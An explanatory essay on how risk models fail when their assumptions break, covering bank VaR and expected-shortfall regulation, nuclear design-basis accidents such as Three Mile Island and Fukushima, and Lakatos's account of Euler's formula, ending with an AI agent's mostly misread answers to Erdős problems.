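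### The exceptions of 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, many banks had too few exceptions. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) studied six Canadian banks over 7,354 trading days and found two exceptions, when accurate models would have produced about 74. These banks were overstating their risk, perhaps to avoid a penalty. Supervisors had little reason to complain, but they could learn almost nothing from so few exceptions about how the models would perform in a crisis.

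Then the models began to underestimate risk. UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007, nearly three times the red-zone threshold, and even more for 2008. Credit Suisse and Deutsche Bank were also well inside the red zone in 2008. The domain assumption (K) that next week's markets would resemble the past year's had become false. A model that weights every day of the past year equally needs months of turbulence before its forecasts reflect the new conditions.

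Counting exceptions also understates the failure, because a loss slightly above VaR counts the same as a catastrophic one. UBS lost $18.7 billion in 2007 on securities linked to American housing. In a 2008 report to shareholders, the bank explained that it had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses on some top-rated mortgage securities and then treated them as fully hedged, so they added little to its VaR. Much like the bond in the example, these securities carried a loss that seemed too unlikely to count but was very large when it came.

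The back-test revealed the failure, but the remedy came late. Moving from the green zone to the red zone raises the multiplier by a third, which is small when volatility has doubled or tripled. The increase also requires a bank to hold more capital just after it has lost some.

### Stressed VaR and the leverage ratio

In its first fix, in July 2009, the Committee kept VaR and added a second measure, "stressed VaR". To calculate it, a bank applies its model to its current holdings but uses market movements from a twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2007–08. The capital requirement became the sum of the two, each with its own multiplier of at least 3. Together with new charges for defaults and complex credit products, this raised large banks' capital requirements for trading by an estimated three to four times.

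Stressed VaR solves the problem of calm data because it does not fall when markets have been quiet. But it is still a quantile, so the bond in the example has a VaR of 0 in any period when its chance of default stays below the threshold. It also protects best against a repeat of a past crisis. For a new kind of security, the bank has to guess how the price would have moved in 2008.

The leverage ratio, which the Committee agreed on in 2010, requires a bank to have capital of at least 3% of its total exposure, however safe its assets seem. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000 and its models treat them as equivalent to 150 of ordinary loans. The risk-based rule requires capital of 8% of 150, which is 12, while the leverage ratio requires 30. Because the leverage ratio does not use a risk model, an error in the bank's models cannot reduce its required capital below 30.

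The drawback of a leverage ratio is that it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. If it is stricter than the risk-based rules, a bank can earn more by replacing safe assets with risky ones. American regulators relaxed their version for the largest banks in November 2025. According to a Federal Reserve memo, they wanted it to be a backstop to the risk-based rules "rather than as a regularly binding constraint". Some banks that reported their leverage only at the end of each quarter also got around the ratio by shrinking their short-term lending and borrowing for those few days, a practice the Basel Committee criticised in 2018.

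### From VaR to expected shortfall

The Committee fully redefined the risk measure in January 2016, in new market-risk standards known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which it revised in 2019. Banks that use their own models must calculate ES at the 97.5% level instead of VaR at 99%. If losses follow a bell curve, the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly when extreme losses are more common than the bell curve implies.

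The standards also build the stress period into the ES calculation, which removes the need for a separate stressed measure. They replace the uniform ten-day period with periods of 10 to 120 days, depending on how long a bank would need to sell or hedge a position in a crisis. They also lower the minimum multiplier from 3 to 1.5.

ES has a statistical disadvantage that VaR does not. Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that ES is not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score to whoever forecasts its true value. Squared error is such a rule for the mean. For the 95% VaR, a suitable rule gives a forecast 0.95 penalty points for every dollar by which the loss exceeds it and 0.05 points for every dollar by which the loss falls short of it. The true VaR has the lowest expected penalty, so supervisors can use this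 rule to rank two banks' VaR models on the same portfolio.

The bond shows why no such rule exists for ES:

1. Portfolio A loses exactly 80 for certain, so its ES is 80. Portfolio B is the bond, whose ES is also 80.
2. Suppose some scoring rule worked. The best forecast would then be 80 for A and 80 for B.
3. Toss a coin and hold A or B depending on the result. The expected score of any forecast is now the average of its expected scores for A and B. Since 80 is best for each, it must be best for the mixture.
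4. But the mixture loses 100 in 2% of cases and 80 in half of them. The worst 5% consist of 2% at 100 and 3% at 80, so its ES is (2 × 100 + 3 × 80) / 5 = 88.

The rule would thus reward a forecast of 80 when the truth is 88, which contradicts the assumption that it works.

Some risk managers concluded that ES could not be back-tested and that regulators were making a mistake. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that this confused two tasks. A supervisor does not have to rank models against each other to decide whether one model is acceptable. They proposed several tests of ES, including one that adds up the losses on days when the bank lost more than its VaR and compares the total with what the model predicted:

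$$Z = 1 - \frac{1}{Tq}\sum_{t\,:\,L_t > \text{VaR}_t} \frac{L_t}{\text{ES}_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of days and $q$ is the share of days in the tail, so with 250 days and a 97.5% level, $Tq$ is 6.25. $Z$ averages 0 if the model is right and below 0 if the model underestimates losses. Acerbi and Székely found that a cutoff of about −0.7 for $Z$ rejects roughly 5% of accurate models across a wide range of distributions. At that cutoff, the tail losses add up to 1.7 times what the model predicted.

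In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that there are scoring rules that work for VaR and ES together, although none works for ES alone. A supervisor who asks each bank for both numbers can therefore rank the banks' models.

Back-testing ES is possible but harder than counting exceptions. The test needs two forecasts for each day instead of one, and an average of the worst 2.5% of days uses only about six observations a year. A single huge loss can decide the result. Rama Cont and colleagues showed in 2010 that this sensitivity to extreme observations is hard to avoid in a subadditive measure.

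Under the revised standards, banks calculate capital with ES, but supervisors still back-test the models with the simpler method of counting exceptions to one-day 99% VaR, using the same three zones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also covers back-tests of individual trading desks, which lose permission to use their models after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The Committee adopted ES to account for the size of rare losses, but a model that correctly predicts how often these losses occur can pass the tests even if it badly underestimates their size.

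### Danielsson's objection

The economist Jón Daníelsson thinks changing the measure does not address the main problem. In "The Emperor Has No Clothes" (2002), he proposed, as a corollary of Goodhart's law, that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. A model estimates risk from a period when banks behaved in a certain way. Once regulators use its output to set capital requirements, banks change their behaviour and the old estimates no longer apply.

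He was particularly concerned about many banks following similar models. Suppose each bank holds as much of an asset as its VaR limit allows. If the asset's volatility doubles, its VaR doubles, and every bank has to sell half its holding. With so many sellers and few buyers, the price falls and volatility rises again, which forces further sales. Each bank's model treats price movements as external, even though the banks' own sales partly cause them.

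In 2012, JPMorgan changed a risk measure that was constraining it. That January, a London investment unit with large positions in credit derivatives exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for four days. The unit was already preparing a new model, which the bank introduced at the end of the month. According to a 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee, the new model cut the unit's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This put the unit back within its limit, and it kept adding to its positions, which roughly tripled in the first quarter and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

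An internal investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled by copying in data by hand. One formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. This halved each change, which made the portfolio look less volatile. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

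The case supports only part of Daníelsson's argument. The spreadsheet error was an implementation fault, and the bank had set the limit itself. One bank's losses cannot show that models fail because everyone uses them. But people check unwelcome numbers more carefully than convenient ones, and this error remained for months in a model that had just resolved the unit's problem with its limit. Using expected shortfall would not have prevented the error, because the same spreadsheet would have produced a figure that was too low.

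Even if Daníelsson is right, the choice of measure still matters. A bank can exploit ES too, for instance by favouring positions whose worst losses do not appear in the data, but it can no longer hide a large known loss by keeping its probability below a threshold. His argument better supports keeping the leverage ratio alongside any risk model, since banks can also manipulate the ratio, but not in the same way.

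The back-test's penalty proved hard to enforce in a crisis. When markets fell in March 2020, banks again had clusters of exceptions, and EU legislators let supervisors disregard those not caused by faults in the models. The 1996 framework already allowed leniency after a sudden change in the markets, but only under "the most extraordinary circumstances".

### Adoption in 2026

Eighteen years after the crisis, large American and European banks still don't have to use expected shortfall (ES) for their capital requirements. Basel Committee members agreed to apply the new standards from January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan have adopted them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026).

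In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing the VaR-based measure with one based on ES (Orrick, 2026). The market-risk part of the proposal would apply only to banks with significant trading activity (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the Fed should finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*). The investment newsletter article *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives 10 December as the date of the vote and reports that the proposal would raise the threshold for market-risk requirements from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading assets and liabilities.

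As of June, the European Commission expected the United Kingdom to start applying the standardised approach, in which regulators set the formula, in 2027 and the rules for banks' own models in 2028.

The EU had already postponed its rules twice, the most that its law allows, because it did not want its banks to face stricter requirements than their American competitors. The rules are due to apply from 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the Commission adopted three years of relief, subject to a period for objections from the European Parliament and the member states (European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). Banks whose requirements would rise under the new rules may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase, so the old rules would in effect continue to determine their total requirement until the end of 2029.

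The relief also weakens a test meant to catch bad models. Under the Basel standards, a trading desk may use its own model only if the model's predicted profits and losses are close enough to those from the desk's actual valuations. The Commission observes that desks have failed this test for reasons that may have nothing to do with faulty models, so for three years the result will not affect capital requirements. The relief also lowers the number of observed prices a risk needs to count as modellable and avoid an additional charge.

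These concessions were partly meant to make internal models more attractive. Few banks anywhere have adopted such models under the new standards, and Bautzer (2026) reports in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the relief has done little to change this in Europe. Banks without an approved model use the standardised approach, which does not involve ES. This approach is also still changing. The Commission is likely to drop a discount on it from the permanent rules, according to Wilkes (2026) in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, while dealers want it to give them credit for diversifying across asset types.

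## Nuclear plants and accidents outside the design assumptions

Reactor meltdowns are too rare for regulators to check a plant the way bank supervisors check a risk model, against two or three exceptions a year. Regulators therefore judge a plant mostly on paper, by asking how it would cope with a set list of accidents and natural hazards, which engineers call the design basis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Design-basis accident* defines such an accident as one that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. The NRC's *Design-basis phenomena* defines the earthquakes, floods and storms on the list in the same way.

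### Why regulators chose a fixed list

The main danger is a loss of cooling. A reactor's fuel still produces about 6% of its full power just after the chain reaction stops, and about 0.5% one day later. Without water to carry this heat away, the core melts. The best-known accident that a plant must be designed to withstand is therefore the sudden, complete break of the largest cooling pipe. The designer has to show that emergency pumps would refill the reactor in time to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).

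In the 1960s, too few reactors had run for anyone to estimate how often pipes or pumps failed. A fixed list of accidents required no such estimates, and applicants and reviewers could settle by calculation whether a design passed. Regulators also expected severe cases to cover milder ones, since pumps that can replace the water lost through a huge break can easily replace what escapes through a small one. For each accident, designers also had to assume that one piece of safety equipment failed.

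Regulators wanted a plant that would not release dangerous amounts of radioactivity in any plausible accident, and they used survival of the accidents on the list as a proxy. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, explains that the American list traditionally came from a chapter of the agency's review manual. When experience revealed dangers outside the list, the NRC added separate requirements, including one for station blackout, the loss of all alternating current at a plant.

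### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as intended. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the cooling system but then stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close.

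Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back. They had been trained to watch the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, and to avoid overfilling it. The leak was at the top of this tank, so the level there rose even as the reactor lost water. Without enough water to cool it, about half the core melted.

The emergency pumps could easily have replaced the lost water, so the assumption that preparing for a large break also covers a small one was correct for the pumps. It did not hold for the operators, because a large break would have been much easier to recognise, and the automatic systems would have dealt with its first minutes before anyone had time to intervene.

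Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the fuel was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

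After the accident the NRC required direct indicators of valve position and better analysis of small leaks. The industry also rewrote its emergency procedures. Operators had previously tried to identify which accident was happening and then followed the instructions for it. Under the new procedures they respond to measurements such as temperature and pressure, whatever the cause, which helps even in an accident nobody has analysed.

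### Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and emergency diesel generators started, as Verma recounts in *Accidents, Paradoxes and the Epistemic Future of Nuclear Policy*. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had assumed a much lower wave.

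| Estimate or event | Height above sea level |
|---|---|
| Licence application, 1966, based on a tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| TEPCO's reassessment, 2002 | 5.7 m |
| TEPCO's update, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's internal trial calculation, 2008 | up to 15.7 m |
| Flooding around reactors 1 to 4, 2011 | about 14 to 15 m |

The water disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators, or the switchgear that connected them. The remaining generator kept reactors 5 and 6 cool, but reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down.

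The 2008 calculation used a 2002 government assessment that a great tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. TEPCO's managers doubted that assessment and asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method further. They did not raise the plant's defences in the meantime, and they reported the 2008 figure to the regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Geologists had also found sand further north that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre, but its builders had chosen ground nearly 15 metres above the sea, and its reactors shut down safely.

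People still disagree about whether TEPCO should have acted. In 2012 a Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the accident "profoundly manmade". But in March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, ruling that the assessment was not reliable enough for them to have foreseen such a wave. Both judgements may be right, because a criminal conviction needs stronger evidence than a decision to waterproof a generator room.

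### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each chain of failures would damage the core and adds up the results. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, completed the first full assessment, the Reactor Safety Study, for the NRC in 1975. The study's central estimate for an American reactor of the time was one core melt per 20,000 years of operation.

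The main tool is the event tree. It starts with an initiating event and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew must restore power before the batteries run out, and one time in ten it fails.

| Sequence after losing the grid | Calculation | Frequency per year |
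|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 |
| Both fail, crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.000018 |
| Both fail, crew does not restore power in time | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |

Core damage from this cause should therefore occur once in 500,000 years. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is valid only if one generator's failure makes the other's no more likely. Suppose one failure in 20 has a cause that also disables the second generator, such as bad fuel or a maintenance error repeated on both. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0004 to

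$$0.02 \times 0.05 + (0.02 \times 0.95)^2 \approx 0.00136$$

and core damage becomes 3.4 times as frequent. A flood is worse. If a wave that cuts the grid connection, drowns both generators and keeps the crew from restoring power strikes once in 1,000 years, it alone causes core damage once in 1,000 years. This is 500 times the original estimate, although every probability in the table may still be correct for an ordinary power cut.

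Regulators knew early on that a single cause could disable several redundant parts at once. The American design criteria of 1971, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters designers should consider. Analysts now routinely include shared failures in their event trees, and many also assess earthquakes and floods, but they can include only causes they have thought of. Before 2011, Japanese operators mostly limited their assessments to failures that began inside the plant.

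A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study's method was sound but that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its risk estimates. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later restored interest in the work, because the study had correctly found that small leaks and equipment failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that dominated the regulations.

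### Defence in depth and FLEX

Engineers had never relied on the list alone. Under the principle of defence in depth, a plant has several successive barriers and safety systems, so that the failure of one does not by itself harm the public. The fuel is a ceramic that holds most radioactive products, and metal tubes enclose it. A steel vessel and pipes enclose the cooling water. A containment building surrounds these barriers, and there are also plans for evacuation.

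At Three Mile Island, the containment held nearly all the radioactivity. The NRC estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about 0.01 millisieverts, a small fraction of a year's natural background. At Fukushima, the containments were smaller, and without cooling the pressure inside rose until they leaked. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel then exploded in the surrounding buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The loss of cooling at Fukushima first melted the fuel and then overloaded the containment, which shows that barriers can share a cause of failure.

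After Fukushima, the American nuclear industry added another layer of protection, called FLEX. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for severe events outside its design basis, and operators stationed portable pumps, generators and hoses at their sites. Planners assumed that a plant had lost all alternating current and its normal source of cooling water, without trying to predict the cause, and worked out how to keep the fuel cool. Operators would first use batteries and other installed equipment, then the portable equipment on site, and then supplies from two national depots.

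FLEX avoids the problem with the event tree because plant staff can connect a pump after a flood without knowing how often such floods occur. But the equipment has to survive the flood, and storing it safely still requires an estimate of how high the water will rise.

### The divided vote of 2019

The NRC had meanwhile sent letters requiring operators to re-evaluate earthquake and flood hazards at their sites using up-to-date information, as Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) recounts. According to Power Magazine, the NRC told 33 plants to do full seismic risk assessments because the re-evaluated hazard exceeded their design basis.

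In December 2016 the agency's staff proposed a rule that would have made FLEX permanent and required protection against the new estimates. The commissioners voted three to two in January 2019 to remove the second requirement. The final rule, NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), turned the post-Fukushima orders into general requirements but left any change to the design assumptions to be decided plant by plant.

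The majority did not reject the new hazard figures. The NRC told staff to use existing procedures to determine whether each plant's licence should change, and noted that much of the re-evaluation was complete. This approach spares plants with ample margin from paying for improvements they do not need.

The dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that operators could keep planning for hazards estimated decades earlier (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons*). In separate views that the NRC published, one commissioner wrote that the rule was supposed to join the two efforts by protecting the FLEX equipment against the re-evaluated hazards. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, made a similar complaint in *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019), and two senators pressed the commissioners on it at a hearing (Exchange Monitor).

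The dissenters had the better argument about the equipment. FLEX exists for floods and earthquakes that exceed the design basis, so it makes little sense to protect it only against events within the design basis. Whether entire plants should meet the new estimates is harder to decide, because the cost is much higher and the benefit varies from site to site.

### Downer's argument

The sociologist John Downer thinks that better estimates cannot solve the problem. In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2018), he introduces the term "epistemic accidents" for accidents that happen because engineers held a false belief they had good reasons to hold.

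His best-known example comes from aviation. In 1988 a large part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a crack would stop at reinforcing straps and open a small flap, which would release the air safely. Its tests supported this, but they used a single large cut. The Aloha aircraft was old and had many tiny cracks along a row of rivets, which joined into one long tear.

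Every safety calculation depends on judgements about which conditions matter and whether a test resembles real use. Some of these judgements will be reasonable but wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand which. A risk assessment omits failures that contradict what the analysts believe, and they cannot estimate how much risk this leaves out of the total.

Reliability figures for airliners are nevertheless fairly accurate. In a paper on jetliners and reactors, Downer argues that this accuracy comes from how the aviation industry learns, and that calculations alone could not achieve it. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, and investigators study every crash. The world has only about 440 power reactors, of many designs, and no country would accept a series of meltdowns to improve them.

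Fukushima fits his definition poorly, because TEPCO already had a calculation close to the tsunami's true height. Three Mile Island had a precedent at Davis-Besse. Downer (2013) argues in *Disowning Fukushima* that official risk calculations stayed credible after the disaster because public accounts of it gave people reasons to treat it as an exception. Blaming TEPCO would be one such reason. Organisations receive many warnings that come to nothing, and the right one is easier to pick out afterwards, but TEPCO's warning concerned a specific hazard at a specific site. A modest precaution, such as moving generators and switchgear uphill, would have helped. The two accidents are therefore better evidence that institutions ignore warnings than that some failures are unforeseeable.

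Regulators and risk analysts accept that their models are incomplete, but say they don't use them in the way Downer suggests. George Apostolakis, a risk analyst who later became an NRC commissioner, argued in 2004 that nobody should base a decision on the models' estimates alone. Analysts use the models mainly to find weak points and compare designs, while defence in depth and safety margins protect against what the models omit. Analysts also study near misses, which are much more common than meltdowns. An event tree helps an engineer decide which of two pumps to improve, which Downer's argument does not do. His objection is strongest against using the overall estimated probability of a meltdown to assure the public that one will not happen.

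### Predicted and observed accidents

In *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (The Ecologist, 2014), Downer also claims that accidents have occurred far more often than official assessments predicted. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five severe core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate estimated in the Reactor Safety Study. But the three Fukushima melts had a shared cause, so for a statistical test it is safer to count them as one accident. That gives three accidents, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years.

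If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing at least three is:

| Assumed frequency per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The record is compatible with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, which the NRC uses as a benchmark for existing plants. It doesn't clearly refute the Reactor Safety Study either, especially as the study covered only American reactors. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's predicted rate implied a 22% chance of at least one. The record rules out an average of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years for the world's reactors so far. Counting partial melts in early and experimental reactors would make the observed frequency higher.

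Analysts reply that an average over 70 years describes plants that operators have since improved or closed, and that Chernobyl's design was unlike anything in the West. This is fair, but it also means that no one can test the figures for new designs. Manufacturers often quote less than one core melt in a million reactor-years for these designs. At that rate, the world's 440 reactors would have to run for more than 2,000 years before anyone should expect one core melt.

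### The design basis since 2025

American regulators are now giving such estimates more influence over the list. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to adopt numerical thresholds so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". In July 2025 the NRC (2025) denied a petition for a more deterministic analysis of cooling-water leaks because it preferred an approach that considers probabilities. Later that year it sought comments on draft guidance, *Treatment of Certain Loss-of-Coolant Accident Locations as Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents*, under which staff could remove pipe breaks at some locations from the list. A new licensing framework, Part 53, followed in March 2026. It is open to any type of reactor and lets designers use risk analysis to determine safety requirements, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

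The rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would go furthest. It would define design-basis events for reactors in general and remove the specific requirement to analyse accidents in which a control rod drops or shoots out of the core. Designers could propose a different accident to analyse instead. Draft guidance sorts initiating events by frequency, as the NRC's independent advisers describe in Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026):

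| Frequency of the initiating event per reactor-year | Category | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design basis | Conservative assumptions, to test the safety-related equipment |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 up to 1 in 10,000 | Beyond design basis | Realistic assumptions, and other equipment may count if the event leaves it intact |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Not credible | None, unless another regulation requires it |

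The guidance uses the upper end of the uncertainty range, so an event with a best estimate of 1 in 20,000 and an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 would belong to the design basis. Station blackout would keep its own rule whatever its frequency. A flood expected once in 1,000 years would easily qualify for the design basis, but only if its frequency had been estimated correctly.

The proposal would also let operators make some changes without NRC approval if their risk assessment shows an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in 2 million per reactor-year. That limit is a hundredth of the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the total frequency, and much smaller than the uncertainty in any plant's total. The difference between two versions of a plant is easier to estimate than the total for either, because many errors affect both versions equally. But if the assessment omits a shared cause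 of several failures, that error may not affect both equally.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal overall but warned that removing prescriptive rules could introduce new vulnerabilities. It suggested considering an event's consequences as well as its frequency. It also noted that the special rules for events such as station blackout came from experience with water-cooled reactors. New reactor types, with different coolants and little operating history, may have weaknesses that those rules don't address, so the committee wanted their defence in depth assessed separately.

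In September the NRC also proposed tying earthquake requirements more closely to risk (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Neither this proposal nor the July one was final by 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order, a rule that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors. If the July proposal takes effect, it will apply to new applications starting 180 days later, and existing plants can choose whether to adopt the new definitions.

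## Correct proofs of the wrong statement in mathematics and software

A mathematical proof covers every case its statement describes, including cases nobody has imagined, whereas a nuclear safety analysis covers only the accidents its authors thought of. Programmers can now prove some facts about software too. But a proof does not show that the statement matches what its authors meant. Mathematicians argued about this for much of the nineteenth century over a simple formula for solids. It has become a practical problem again because AI systems write proofs faster than people can work out what the proofs show.

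### Euler's formula

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If $V$ is the number of corners, $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces, then

$$V - E + F = 2$$

For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof for all polyhedra:

1. Imagine the surface is made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. This lowers $V - E + F$ by 1.
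2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so $V - E + F$ stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, so $V - E + F$ still does not change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original solid had 2.

Soon afterwards Simon Lhuilier pointed out a counterexample. He got the idea from a friend's collection of crystals, some of which had another crystal inside. A cube with a cubic hollow has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Cauchy's first step fails because removing a face from the outer cube leaves the inner one closed.

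The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold this history as a classroom dialogue in which pupils defend the positions of real mathematicians. He named several ways of responding to a counterexample, of which four matter most here:

| Response | What mathematicians do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Give up the formula | It still holds for countless solids |
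| Monster-barring | Redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube is not one | The next counterexample needs another definition |
| Exception-barring | Limit the formula to solids without hollows or tunnels, or to some other safe group | The list of exceptions may be incomplete, or the safe group too small |
| Lemma-incorporation | Find the step of the proof that fails and make it a condition of the theorem | Another step may fail too |

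Ernest de Jonquières defended Euler's formula for polyhedra (vertices − edges + faces = 2) by ruling that counterexamples were not polyhedra, a tactic Lakatos called monster-barring. In 1890 he argued that the hollow cube was really two polyhedra. A picture frame with mitred corners, for which 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, was harder to dismiss, so he added a requirement about how planes cut through a solid. Lakatos notes that this requirement also excluded some dented solids that obey the formula.

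Lhuilier preferred to list exceptions, and both he and his editor seem to have thought his list complete. Twenty years later, Johann Hessel found another exception, two pyramids that touch along an edge or at a corner. Limiting the formula to convex solids, those without dents, is safer but excludes many other solids for which it is true. An L-shaped block is not convex, but its 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces still give 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

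Lakatos favoured lemma-incorporation, which turns the failed step of a proof into a condition of the theorem. The theorem then covers only solids that can be stretched flat after losing a face, which excludes the hollow cube and the picture frame. But a small cube sitting in the middle of a larger one's top can be stretched flat, and its vertices minus edges plus faces come to 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2. Here the proof's second step fails, because the exposed top of the larger cube is a ring, and a single diagonal across a ring does not divide it in two. The theorem therefore also needs the condition that any diagonal splits a face into two pieces.

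Exception-barring resembles containment because mathematicians keep the formula but restrict its use, much as the FDA restricted two heart drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias. Monster-barring and lemma-incorporation are both forms of redefinition. Monster-barring changes the meaning of a word while the formula looks the same, whereas lemma-incorporation adds a visible condition. In the S, K and R scheme, lemma-incorporation moves a false assumption from K into the claim. The ring-shaped face is an example of recurrence through a new gap.

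Lakatos was too hard on monster-barring, or narrowing a definition to exclude counterexamples, in one respect, since a narrower definition can be useful. One that August Möbius wrote to exclude Hessel's touching pyramids still appears in textbooks. But taken to its extreme, monster-barring makes a theorem worthless. A pupil in Lakatos's dialogue sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies Euler's formula, and a nineteenth-century mathematician had seriously proposed something close to this.

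### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which soon became a testing ground for AI. In the first week of December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, reported how many answers survived each check:

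| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's own checker judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

Five of the 13 seemed to be new, though three of those settled only part of a problem. The other eight already had solutions in the literature.

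The remaining 50 correct answers were to questions Erdős had not meant to ask. Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous terms. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team had not passed them on to Aletheia. "Convolution", for example, can mean the sum of $f(a)g(b)$ over all pairs with $a + b = n$ or over all pairs with $ab = n$. Both meanings are standard, and the choice can turn a hard problem into an easy one. In other cases, Bloom's site or Erdős's own papers contained a slip or left out a condition.

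Most of the correct answers were to the wrong problems, partly because those problems were easier. Suppose 60 of the 700 statements were much easier as Aletheia interpreted them than as Erdős meant them. If it solved 80% of those and 2% of the others, it would give 48 correct answers to wrong problems and about 13 to the intended ones. Fewer than 9% of the statements would account for almost 80% of the correct answers. A much better system that solved half of the other 640 would give 320 correct answers to the intended problems and the same 48 to wrong ones. More capable AI can thus make such errors a smaller share of the results without making any statement more reliable.

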